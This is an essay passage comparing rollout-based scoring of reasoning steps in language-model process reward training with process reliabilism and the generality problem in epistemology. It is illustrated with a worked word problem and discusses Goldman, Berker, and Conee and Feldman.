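# Rollout success rates as a measure of reliability, and the generality problem

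## How steps are scored by sampling, and what reliabilism claims

A language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can write out its solution to a problem in steps. To score a step, researchers have a model finish the solution many times from that point and calculate the share of attempts that end in the correct answer. This share is the step's rollout success rate. Researchers use these scores to train models that grade reasoning and to train the reasoning models themselves.

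Process reliabilism is a theory in epistemology that says a belief is justified when a reliable type of process produced it, meaning a type that mostly yields true beliefs. Its long-standing difficulty is the generality problem, which arises because any one episode of belief formation belongs to many types at once, and those types can differ in reliability.

The rollout success rate appears to measure the sort of quantity that reliabilists have in mind. However, the two literatures have developed mostly separately, so the connection is largely an inference from one to the other, which writers in either field have seldom stated.

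### Scoring one solution

Take a short word problem. Pens cost 3 dollars each. Maya buys four, pays with a 20-dollar note and splits the change equally between her two children. How much does each child get? The answer is 4 dollars. Suppose a model writes this solution:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = 6 dollars.
3. Each child gets 6 ÷ 2 = 3 dollars.

The second step contains a mistake. We score the steps with a policy, which is a language model together with its sampling settings. This policy, called the completer, can differ from the one that wrote the solution. For each step, the completer receives the prefix (the problem plus all steps up to and including that one) and samples several continuations, or rollouts, each running to a final answer.

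Suppose it samples eight continuations per step. The counts here are invented but plausible. From the first prefix, seven continuations reach 4 dollars and one goes wrong later. From the second, seven carry the mistaken 6 forward, while one redoes the subtraction and gets the right answer. After the third step, almost nothing is left to write, and all eight continuations end with 3.

| Prefix ends at | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
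|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If K of N continuations reach the correct answer, the two labels are:

soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 if K = 0

The faulty subtraction gets the maximum hard label because one continuation in eight corrected the error. Its soft label is far lower than the first step's.

Another eight continuations from the same prefix might give a different K, but the step value, V, stays fixed. V is the probability that a continuation sampled from the prefix by a stated completer reaches the correct answer. If the continuations are independent draws, K follows a binomial distribution, so K/N has expected value V and standard deviation √(V(1 − V)/N). For V = 0.5 and N = 8 the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the same prefix could easily score 0.375 one time and 0.625 the next. Li, Huang and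 colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore object to the usual practice of training a model to reproduce K/N as though it were the true probability. Their own model outputs a distribution over possible values of V, and they train it to give high probability to the observed count.

The hard label instead has an expected value of 1 − (1 − V)^N, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds. With V at 0.125, that chance is 0.41 for four continuations, 0.66 for eight and more than 0.999 for sixty-four. Extra sampling makes the soft label less noisy without changing its expected value, but it raises the expected value of the hard label. With enough continuations, any step from which success is possible counts as good.

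### From backgammon to Math-Shepherd

"Rollout" is a backgammon term for a way to estimate the expected value of a position. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a mid-1990s paper cited here by the date of a later online copy, explains the method. A program plays the position out to the end many times with different dice, using one fixed policy P to choose the moves for both sides. The average result, in points won or lost, estimates the position's value. To pick a move, the program does this for each candidate and takes the one with the best average. Tesauro and Galperin write V_P(x, a) for the expected value of taking action a in state x and following P from then on.

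The method worked well even with a weak P. One simple neural network lost an average of 0.52 points per game against the basic level of TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program. When the same network's rollouts chose the moves, the average loss fell to 0.01. Competing moves often differ by about a hundredth of a point, so telling them apart takes ten thousand or more trials per candidate. The researchers also distrusted one of their better results, because the grades came from rollouts by the same network that had improved.

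In backgammon, much of the variation comes from the dice, whose odds don't depend on who is playing. When a completer finishes Maya's arithmetic problem eight times, all the variation between attempts comes from the completer's own sampling. A completer that always wrote its most likely continuation would make the same attempt every time, so every prefix would score 0 or 1.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to written mathematics, inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, a family of game-playing methods. Until then, training a process reward model (a model that scores each step of a solution) had generally meant paying people to label steps. Shao and colleagues defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and the two labels above are their estimates of that potential. They argue briefly that reasoning exists to reach well-founded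 outcomes, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. They grant that the definition lets in some noise.

For training data, they sampled solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. A completer with 7 billion parameters produced eight continuations from each step. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained the reward model on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn a two-way label as a choice between two special tokens, with no change to its design.

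The resulting model was useful for both selecting solutions and training other models. To select a solution, it scored each of 256 candidates by its worst step and picked the one with the highest score. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, this reached 44.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 40.4% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions and 39.4% for a majority vote over answers. Using its scores as the reward in training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when training used whole-solution scores.

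These results show that the labels carry usable information, but they don't establish what the labels measure. Shao and colleagues checked this only on a small sample of 160 GSM8K steps, which they labelled by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations rose, which they attributed to false positives. This is expected from the formula for the hard label, since even a poor prefix yields a success with enough attempts. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels as sampling increased, yet reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

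Researchers still use sampled labels of this kind to train process reward models. Li and colleagues, for example, use a public dataset with sixteen continuations per prefix. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and adjusts towards whatever earned reward, researchers now also use the success rates directly for credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for the result. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step by the success rate of four continuations from the model in training, with no separate reward model. Average accuracy on four video-reasoning benchmarks was 59.7%, against 57.6% when only final answers were rewarded. Some researchers distinguish a step's potential to lead to success from its correctness, as *DuaShepherd* (2025) does in contrasting sampled labels with human ones.

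### Process reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) is the standard statement of reliabilism. Goldman wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which already include the idea of justification. He allowed himself to use truth, belief, causation and frequency.

Goldman developed his account of justified belief by examining earlier ones that failed. He rejects, for example, the proposal that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees its truth. Belief in any mathematical truth passes that test, because a mathematical truth could not be false. Goldman imagines that Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is not justified, even though it cannot be false. A teacher makes much the same judgment when giving no credit for a right answer with nonsensical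 working. Goldman concluded that the failed proposals all ignored what caused the belief.

Goldman lists some bad causes of belief: confused reasoning, wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, mere hunch or guesswork, and hasty generalization. These all "tend to produce error a large proportion of the time", while standard perception, remembering, good reasoning and introspection generally yield truths. So he proposes that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

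Justification on this account comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpses it from far away, and Goldman explains the difference by the error rates of the two kinds of looking. He doesn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false, and he sets no exact threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that presumably well over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true. By that standard a hard label is a poor test of reliability, since a step gets one even if only one rollout in eight succeeds.

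Goldman also left open whether "tendency" means how often a process actually yields truth over the long run or how often it would in other realistic circumstances. He says people ordinarily assume that the two roughly agree. The soft label and the step value differ in a similar way, since the soft label is a frequency in an actual sample and the step value is the probability that this frequency estimates.

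Reasoning needs a separate condition, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, and the reasoning shouldn't count as unreliable for that. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. A belief reached by inference is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were justified. Whether a belief is justified thus depends on its whole history, back to processes such as perception that take no beliefs as input.

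Goldman's theory differs from its rivals in making justification depend on a belief's history. On a traditional view, a justification is an argument or set of reasons that the believer could give if challenged, and whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's state of mind at the time. Goldman doesn't require the believer to be able to give reasons, and he doesn't make justification depend only on their current state of mind. Someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten it may be unable to defend the belief. Goldman still counts it as justified, because it was formed on good evidence and memory preserved it.

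Critics found reliabilism too generous. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against his having it. One day the power leads him to believe, with nothing else to support the belief, that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet BonJour judged it unjustified, and many readers are inclined to agree. Goldman had already addressed a similar case, in which a man ignores strong evidence that his memories are false. Under Goldman's revised principle, a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available, such as weighing evidence he already had, that would have led him to give the belief up. Norman has no such evidence, so the revision does not obviously apply to him. If BonJour is right, a high success rate is not enough for justification, however carefully it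 is measured.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to measure. Goldman treats a process as a type (a repeatable kind) rather than a token (a particular episode in which it operates), because only types have statistical properties such as producing truth 80% of the time. He saw at once that a type's reliability depends partly on how broadly one describes it, and he admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing the description.

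Rollouts have the same dependence, though the notation doesn't always show it. Tesauro and Galperin included the policy in their symbol, V_P. Li and colleagues define the success probability of a prefix given the problem and the steps so far, with no symbol for the completer, although a completer must produce every success they count. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, makes the dependence explicit when it states that averaging over continuations gives an unbiased estimate only for the declared sampling protocol.

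The mistaken subtraction in Maya's problem happened once, so it has no success rate on its own. When the completer continued from that prefix, it succeeded one time in eight. The model that wrote the step might get 99 in 100 two-digit subtractions right, and its success rate on three-step word problems might be different again. Each of these rates is true of a class that includes the step or the attempt to finish from it. Which class gives the reliability of the process that produced the step?

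## What the success rate of continuations is the reliability of

All eight continuations from the second step of Maya's problem began after the mistaken subtraction was written, so none of them helped produce it. Process reliabilism evaluates a belief by the process that formed it, whereas a step value is computed from answers the completer writes after the step. So before choosing a class of continuations to count, one should ask whether their success rate is the reliability of anything, and if so, of what.

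Reliabilism is a theory of beliefs, whereas a step is a piece of text. For the comparison, it is enough that a step can make a claim, that the claim is true or false, and that some repeatable procedure led to it.

A backward-looking measurement would return to the prefix that ends at step 1, have the policy that wrote the solution write its next step a hundred times, and count how many of those steps are true. If 99 are true, the process "write the next step from here" is about 99% reliable, and the mistaken subtraction was a rare failure. If that is the right description of the process, reliabilism counts the mistaken step as justified even though it is false, because a reliable process produced it. Yet the soft label for the same step was 0.125.

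The backward-looking figure requires a judgment on every sampled step. *Math-Shepherd* introduced its labels to avoid that work, since checking a final answer takes only an answer key. The success rate of continuations might measure the reliability of finishing the problem, the conditional reliability of the reasoning that follows the step, or the step's usefulness for reaching the truth.

### The reliability of finishing from here

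On the most literal reading, the process is "reason on from this prefix with this completer". Each continuation is a token of this type, its final answer is the output, and the step value is the probability that the output is true. Write x for the problem, h for the steps so far, π for the completer and c for a continuation. Then

V(x, h) = Σ π(c | x, h) · correct(c)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations, π(c | x, h) is the probability that the completer writes c, and correct(c) is 1 if c ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. Once someone names the problem, the prefix and the completer, nothing in the formula is vague. Epistemologists' usual examples of processes, such as vision or memory, are much less precise.

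On this reading, V also helps someone decide whether to accept whatever answer the completer produces from a prefix. The estimate is 0.875 after Maya's first step, so the answer is probably right, but it drops to 0.125 after her second, so the answer is probably wrong.

However, the rate then bears on the final answer, not directly on the step. The step is only where the process starts, and the process can go badly from an excellent starting point. Suppose a model opens a hard competition problem with a correct and well-chosen substitution, and a weak completer fails in all eight attempts to finish the solution. Finishing from there is unreliable, but the substitution is sound. Conversely, a strong completer can recover from almost any mistake, so a false step can get a high value.

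Once a solution has reached its answer, the completer only has to repeat it, so the success rate is close to 1 if the answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as a careful derivation of the same answer, although one purpose of Goldman's theory was to tell them apart.

### Truths from true inputs

Conditional reliability, Goldman's separate standard for inference, requires only that true premises mostly lead to true conclusions. It looks like a better match, because a continuation is an inference from the steps before it. The match is close after Maya's first step, because the problem and the claim that the pens cost 12 dollars are both true, and the completer reaches a true answer from them about seven times in eight.

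After the second step the match fails, because one of the inputs is false. The reasoning in the seven continuations that halved the 6 dollars was faultless, and would have led to the right answer if the figure for the change had been true. The eighth succeeded only by rejecting that figure. So the soft label counts seven correct inferences as failures, and the only success it counts is the continuation that didn't make the inference.

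Epistemologists have discussed a similar case, in which an evil demon makes all of a victim's perceptions of the world false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Lyons's point that the victim's inferences can still be conditionally reliable, which is good in its own right. The same is true of the inferences in the seven continuations. Goldman requires justified inputs as well as good inference, so if the figure of 6 was unjustified, their answer of 3 is also unjustified, but because of the input rather than the inference.

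The difference is easy to express over a large set of prefixes. Let t be the fraction of prefixes whose steps are all true, c the completer's success rate from those, and r its success rate from prefixes that contain a false step. Then

average success = t·c + (1 − t)·r

Conditional reliability is c, the success rate from true prefixes, but rollouts measure the average success rate over true and false prefixes. If a share t = 0.8 of prefixes are true, and the success rate is c = 0.875 from true prefixes and r = 0.125 from false ones, the average is 0.725. A weaker completer that started only from true prefixes could get the same score. Recovering c from the average requires sorting the prefixes into true and false, which is the labelling work that rollouts were supposed to replace.

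The formula also suggests why soft labels can find mistakes. If c is high and r is low, a sudden drop in success from one step to the next is good evidence that the later step is false. The drop is a symptom of the error and doesn't measure how the step came about. This evidence weakens as completers get better at repairing errors, because r rises.

### Usefulness and the trade-off objection

*Math-Shepherd* defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is closer to usefulness than to either kind of reliability. On this reading, a step is good because correct answers tend to follow when it is written.

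In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker (2013) illustrates a philosophical objection to judging beliefs this way with a case that goes back to Roderick Firth's 1978 lectures. In Berker's version, which he owes to Richard Fumerton, a scientist has concluded after long thought that God does not exist. A religious organisation gives grants only to believers, and the scientist is too poor a liar to pretend to be one. If he could bring himself to believe in God, he would get a grant, and his research would then give him many true beliefs and rid him of many false ones. Berker expects most people to agree that these benefits would not make his belief in God justified.

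Berker concludes from the case that a belief's tendency to bring about true beliefs on other matters is irrelevant to whether it is justified. He calls this principle the separateness of propositions. The name adapts the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss.

A false step that is later corrected has the same structure. Suppose the completer tends to check subtractions that look odd. After "the change is 20 − 12 = 6", it usually adds 12 and 6, gets 18 instead of 20, and corrects the change to 8. It then continues more carefully and makes no further mistakes, and seven of eight continuations reach 4 dollars. After the correct step, "the change is 8", it checks nothing, and two of eight continuations omit dividing the money between the children. These invented counts give the false step a value of 0.875 and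 the correct step 0.75.

The false step is the better choice for someone deciding which text to give this completer. But the claim that the change is 6 dollars is still false, it came from a careless subtraction, and the later success gives no reason to believe it. Berker adds that a belief gets no justification from leading to a true belief about the same proposition at a later time, so it doesn't help that the correction concerns the same subtraction.

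Sometimes a belief helps to make itself true, which *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* treats separately as self-promotion. For example, a model that writes "this method will work" might succeed because it then persists with the method for longer. The high success rate would not show that the model had grounds for the claim when it wrote it.

Usefulness is a more suitable standard for choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* distinguishes theories that evaluate beliefs from those that evaluate actions connected with inquiry, such as Philip Kitcher's work on scientific communities. Kitcher asked how researchers should divide themselves among competing programmes. A newcomer may help the community most by joining the programme less likely to succeed, if one more person would improve its chances more than those of its rival. A scientist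 can have good reason to join such a programme without being justified in believing its main theory.

Many steps in mathematical reasoning are also choices, such as trying a small case or drawing a diagram. A proof by contradiction begins by supposing something false. "Suppose that the square root of 2 is a fraction" is a very good first step, and its value can rightly be high, since nobody asserts the supposition. People who train a model also need to know how useful a step is, and they often measure this by how much the step changes the value. The trade-off objection applies when someone uses the same number to judge a claim that the step asserts.

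### Goldman's reply

Berker aimed his objection at every theory that explains justification by what promotes true belief. Process reliabilism is the best-known of these theories, and Goldman replied in 2015. Berker and Goldman agree about the grant-seeking scientist. As Berker explains in *Reply to Goldman* (2015), when reliabilists say that a process must yield mostly true beliefs, "yield" has to mean "immediately yield". The process that gave the scientist his belief in God directly produced only that belief, and his later discoveries came from other processes. Under reliabilism, those discoveries therefore don't count toward the justification of his belief. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes reliabilism as arguably a restricted form of consequentialism, one that ignores most of a belief's consequences. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why No True Reliabilist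 Should Endorse Reliabilism*, put the point in terms of side-constraints, which mean that one should not believe some things even if believing them would have very good effects on one's other beliefs.

The defence works, but it removes any support that reliabilism might have given to the usefulness reading. The final answer is downstream of the step, as the discoveries are of the scientist's belief, so if the discoveries don't count in favour of the belief, correct answers don't count in favour of the step. A reliabilist can still count correct answers in favour of the process of finishing, and so of the answer.

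Berker thinks the restriction to immediate results is poorly motivated. He asks why, if true belief is the goal, only the most direct way of causing it should count. A reliabilist who gave up the restriction could treat successful rollouts as support for a step, but could not then easily deny that the grant supports the scientist's belief.

The real disagreement is over a different case, in which someone who considers whether a number is prime always concludes that it is not. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so over a wide enough range nearly all of these beliefs are true, and the process produces each of them directly. Reliabilism seems to imply that this person is justified in believing that 7 is not prime. Berker takes it as obvious that they are not. The process's success on many propositions should not excuse its failure on a few others.

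Berker reports several replies from Goldman. One is that people would probably use such a process on small numbers, many of which are prime, so its success rate would be poor. Berker answers by limiting the case to numbers with three to thirty digits. If these come up equally often, about 98.5% of the beliefs are true, and the belief that 101 is not prime still looks unjustified. Goldman also says that his theory covers only inborn psychological processes, while the rule about primes seems to be learned. Berker asks the reader to imagine that it is inborn.

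A more promising reply is that the process is too specialised. Goldman wanted relevant processes to be "content-neutral", and by 2015 he took this to mean that they handle many different contents, both as inputs and as outputs. Berker responds by extending the process so that it also produces beliefs on many other subjects, all of them true. However varied the process becomes, the belief that 101 is not prime is no better founded than before. Goldman's remaining suggestion was that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of approved processes. Berker objects that this describes how people attribute justification and leaves open what makes a belief justified.

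In Berker's view, Goldman's replies seem to concede that if such a process existed and were the relevant one, a high success rate would not be enough to justify the belief. The replies try to show that the case can't arise or that it involves the wrong kind of process, but they don't defend the belief as justified.

*A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014) maintains that reliabilism withstands Berker's argument. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that the separateness of propositions does not support a ban on trade-offs between beliefs, whether or not it is modelled on the separateness of persons. If Sharadin is right, Berker's general principle needs another defence. The judgment about Maya's change holds either way, because one can allow some of these trade-offs and still deny that a careless subtraction becomes well founded when the completer later corrects it.

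### Computational reliabilism

The literal reading fits rollouts best of the three, as long as we take the rate to be about the final answer. It is also the closest to the main attempt to apply reliabilism to algorithms, which Juan Durán calls computational reliabilism.

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek developed the view for computer simulations. A simulation can go through far more steps than any person could inspect, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification required someone to inspect every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified if the simulation is a reliable process, and they name four sources of evidence that it is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

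In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to other algorithms, especially machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Durán adds that people must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", which cover its technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and how a community comes to accept its results.

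The indicators matter because Durán doesn't think a high score is enough. He discusses an image classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the classifier scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, which they took as a sign that the original result didn't come from overfitting. Durán replies that facial features alone cannot justify the belief that someone is a criminal, however accurately the program sorts the photographs. His reply is in some tension with his definition, since a program that really was right 95% of the time would produce mostly true outputs. The extra requirements about how people build and check the algorithm have to explain why such a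 program would still not count as reliable.

Durán also separates the correctness of final results from the proper execution of steps, and rollouts measure the first. Like his indicators, they let an evaluator assess a process without tracing its inner workings. But his definition applies to an algorithm and its outputs, so applying it to one step in the middle of a solution extends it. By his standard, a success rate from one prefix would be a single performance figure and would need support from other evidence, such as the source of the answer key and whether the problem appeared in the completer's training data.

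Durán holds that an algorithm's reliability is a propensity, not just a track record. The algorithm has this tendency to produce true outputs whether or not anyone runs it. Durán contrasts this view with what he calls Goldman's frequentist reliabilism, though he adds that nothing in his chapter depends on the choice. The label is a little unfair to the early Goldman, who left both options open in his 1979 paper. There he listed "is probable", in either the frequency or the propensity sense, among the expressions that a theory of justified belief may use.

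The choice between propensities and frequencies can matter a good deal for human beliefs, because a propensity depends on what would happen in situations that never occur, and people may disagree about those. A completer's propensities are easier to determine, since its sampling probabilities fix the step value in the formula above even if nobody ever runs a continuation from that prefix. Preferring propensities to frequencies therefore changes little about what rollouts measure.

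The range of cases is harder to settle. To explain his preference, Durán quotes William Alston, who holds that a reliable instrument would usually give favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases if and when they occur". A completer that samples eight continuations of Maya's problem covers a range of only one problem.

### One question, many attempts

Reliability in the ordinary sense covers many questions. Adler (2005) quotes another of Alston's statements, in which a reliably formed belief is formed in a way that "can be depended upon generally" to produce truths. A thermometer is reliable if it is right on both hot and cold days, and reading it eight times in the same minute would not show this. Rollouts are like those repeated readings, because they keep the question fixed and vary only the attempt.

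One advantage of keeping the question fixed is that success on other questions can't offset failure on this one. The person who believes that no number is prime is right 98.5% of the time over Berker's range, but the same process succeeds 0% of the time when scored on 101 alone. Rollouts on 101 would reveal this failure, which is hidden in the average.

The disadvantage appears when a completer has memorised the answer. Suppose that Maya's problem was in its training data and that it now writes "4 dollars" whatever comes before. It succeeds after the correct first step, after the faulty subtraction, and after an irrelevant line about the weather, so every prefix gets a soft label of 1. If Maya instead pays with a 50-dollar note, each child should get 19 dollars, and the completer has to work out the answer. It might then succeed from half of the correct prefixes and almost none of the faulty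 ones. The original scores accurately measured its success on the original problem, but they gave no information about the reasoning in the steps.

A method that always produces one necessary truth has the same defect. Someone who answers every question by forming the belief that 17 is prime has a perfect success rate, because that belief is always true. Switching from frequencies to propensities doesn't help, because 17 would be prime in any circumstances. Yet the method would have produced the same belief no matter what the person had learned, calculated or been told. This resembles the case of Nelson, whose confused reasoning ended in a mathematical truth, except that here the process can never produce a false belief.

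Arithmetic problems are especially open to this trouble. The wording of Maya's problem fixes the prices and the payment, so the answer follows necessarily, and any process that settles on "4" will succeed every time, whether it got there by good reasoning or bad. Goldman's demand for many different contents did little against the case of the primes, but it works well here. A method with a single output fails it, and so does a completer that succeeds only by repeating one stored answer.

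One could stop memorised answers from helping by rewriting Maya's problem with new prices and payments, putting a corresponding step into each version, and averaging the success rates. But someone would have to decide what counts as a corresponding step. The mistaken line could be described as "subtract the cost from the payment and get it wrong", as "subtract the cost from the payment", or as "write the second step of a word problem". Steps fitting the first description would nearly always be false and steps fitting the second nearly always true, and each description would give the same line a different score.

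## The generality problem and its two extremes

Philosophers were arguing about how to describe a process long before anyone scored reasoning steps by sampling. The best-known statement of the problem is Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), which uses a simple example. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common kinds of tree, looks out of a window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple in plain view, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, and a reliabilist would like to explain this by saying that a reliable process produced it.

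### One tree, many types

Conee and Feldman start from what physically happened. Light from the tree entered Smith's eyes, and a chain of events in her optic nerves and brain caused the belief. That chain happened only once, so it has no reliability of its own. Reliability is a tendency, and tendencies belong to lasting things, such as an eye, or to repeatable types, such as forming a belief by sight. So the reliabilist has to consider the types to which the chain belongs.

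The chain belongs to as many types as it has properties. Smith formed a belief by sight. She also went from a retinal image with certain exact features to the belief that a maple was near, and she judged a tree's species from the shape of its leaves. Because a window pane is solid, she also judged by sight the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. That type describes correctly what Smith did, but it is very unreliable, since most solid obstructions are not transparent. Sight in general is fairly reliable, and identifying a maple by the look of its leaf is much more so. Beddor (2026) adds sillier types in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, including vision on a Tuesday afternoon and forming a belief about a maple by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes.

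Reliabilism therefore doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone picks a type. Conee and Feldman complain that philosophers often describe the process in one way, decide whether that type is reliable, and announce what reliabilism implies about the case, overlooking that another true description might have reversed the answer. Better measurement wouldn't help, because someone who knew the exact success rate of every type on the list would still not know which rate determines whether the belief is justified.

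Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, asks whether the generality problem is that reliabilism offers no practical method for deciding who is justified. He finds this objection uninteresting, because rival theories offer no such method either and Feldman himself had said he was not making it. People who score steps by sampling do need a method, and they always have one, because running the program fixes a completer and a prefix. But they may still have no reason to think that this completer and prefix give the step's reliability.

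### The type and the situations

Conee and Feldman say that reliabilists must both choose the type and specify which situations count when assessing its reliability. Even if sight is the right type for Smith's belief, reliabilists still have to decide whether its failures in fog count against it, and whether to count only what has actually happened or also what would happen in other circumstances.

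For this second task, Conee and Feldman borrow a formula from Alston, on which a type is reliable exactly when most of the beliefs it would produce are true across many different situations "of the sort we typically encounter". They acknowledge that it is unclear who "we" are, and whether perception during space travel would still be atypical if space travel became common. They also note that people may perceive especially well in rare emergencies, and that beliefs formed then could be justified even if the process does badly in typical situations. They don't try to resolve these problems, because they think nobody can complete the first task.

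With rollouts, one natural option is to treat the completer as the type and the problem and prefix as the situation. Researchers then usually test the completer in only one situation, whereas Alston requires many. Alternatively, if the process is "reason on from this prefix with this completer", the prefix is part of the type, and only the completer's random choices vary.

### What a solution has to do

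Conee and Feldman require a solution to be a principled, general rule, because anyone can get the right verdicts by choosing a convenient type for each case. They compare such choices to a theory that "the suitable type of horse" wins races. The theory explains nothing if the theorist waits until the race is over and then calls whatever features the winner had "suitable". The rule may be vague or depend on context, but it must pick a type wherever there is a definite fact about justification.

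They also require the rule to give defensible verdicts. Any rule that assigns each episode a single type yields a version of reliabilism, but they expect most of these versions to be preposterous. For example, a rule that typed beliefs by the day of the week would apply to every belief but would be useless.

Finally, a solution has to remain reliabilist, so its types must not build in some other standard of justification. Conee and Feldman illustrate this with a theory that recognises only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". If the first type mostly produces true beliefs and the second doesn't, the theory gives plausible verdicts, at least to an evidentialist, who thinks that justification depends on the believer's evidence. It is also perfectly general. But to apply it, someone must first decide whether the evidence is adequate, and that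 decision already settles whether the belief is justified, so the success rate adds nothing.

Someone could take the same shortcut with rollouts by sorting steps into those that the earlier lines support well and those that they support badly, sampling continuations from both groups, and reporting that the first group succeeds more often. The rates could be accurate, but the person would have already graded the steps by sorting them. More subtly, a researcher might try several completers and keep the one whose labels agree best with human graders. This is a sensible way to calibrate an instrument, and a researcher can apply it as a general rule. However, the graders' standard then determines which success rate counts, so the success rate can't be what makes a step good.

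Conee and Feldman apply this requirement strictly to reasoning. In a note they consider sorting inferences by pattern, so that Maya's second step might fall under "subtract the cost from the payment". They say reliabilism would then amount to the familiar view that a belief is justified if it is inferred from justified beliefs in a way that is likely to preserve truth. They think this violates the spirit of the theory, because processes would serve only as an indirect way to refer to relations between propositions. That seems too strict. Goldman used the term conditional reliability for how often an inference leads from truths to truths, and one can define it without mentioning evidence or good reasons. A reliabilist could accept the view and lose little, but would still have to say how broadly to draw each pattern.

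Conee and Feldman look for a suitable rule in common sense, science and conversational context, and reject every candidate. Science, for example, offers too many types. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. All three types are physically real, and Conee and Feldman expect psychology to offer too many types for beliefs as well. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Their argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete their list of candidates is, and they allow that someone may have a brand new idea. Beddor, who reviews later proposals, thinks work in cognitive science gives some reason to find their verdict too pessimistic, but he describes the debate as still open.

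### Too narrow and too broad

A rule can fail by choosing types that are too narrow (the single-case problem) or too broad (the no-distinction problem). Both names come from Feldman (1985), *Reliability and Justification*.

The single-case problem arises when a type is so narrow that it has only one instance. Olsson imagines a man who believes he has won the lottery because he read it in his local newspaper. Forming beliefs by reading the local newspaper is probably a reliable process. But the way he formed his belief also belongs to a type whose only instance is this man forming this belief. That type has a success rate of 100% if he has won and 0% if he hasn't. A rule that chose such types would make every true belief justified and every false belief unjustified. Nelson's mathematical belief, which he reached by confused reasoning, would be as justified as one reached by proof.

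The no-distinction problem arises when a type is so broad that beliefs that plainly differ in justification get the same score. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, illustrates it with the type "inferring". This includes careful inferences, hasty generalisations and the fallacy of concluding that it has rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. If inferring is the relevant type, all of these produce equally justified beliefs. Conee and Feldman give a narrower type, the brief glance, which can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about exactly how many leaves the tree has.

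Adding detail to a type helps to separate good beliefs from bad ones, but a rule that keeps adding detail ends with types that each contain a single case, and it can go wrong well before then. Conee and Feldman consider a rule that includes in the type every feature that causally contributed to the belief, from the initial experience onwards. In their example, Smith recognises an elm by the look of its leaf. Jones counts the notches along the leaf's edge and divides by six, which he calls his tree number. He gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, both processes always end in a true belief, so the rule makes Jones as justified as Smith. Jones's type can have many instances, since he could repeat his routine at other elms with the same kind of leaf, but it excludes the trees on which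 his method would fail.

Some beliefs may have no suitable type anywhere between the extremes. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describes a historian who concludes that an ancient king, Alberich, freed the Mythrian people from slavery. One chronicler dates their release to about the right time. Coins and pottery from where they settled carry the words "We thank Alberich". Another chronicler complains that Alberich gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities, and a pamphlet of the period calls Mythrian slaves commodities. Together these strongly support the conclusion, but Baker-Hytch argues that no process type gives an intuitively correct verdict for beliefs like this. If he is right, the problem is worst for long inferences from many premises, which are often needed in mathematics and science.

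### Both extremes in rollouts

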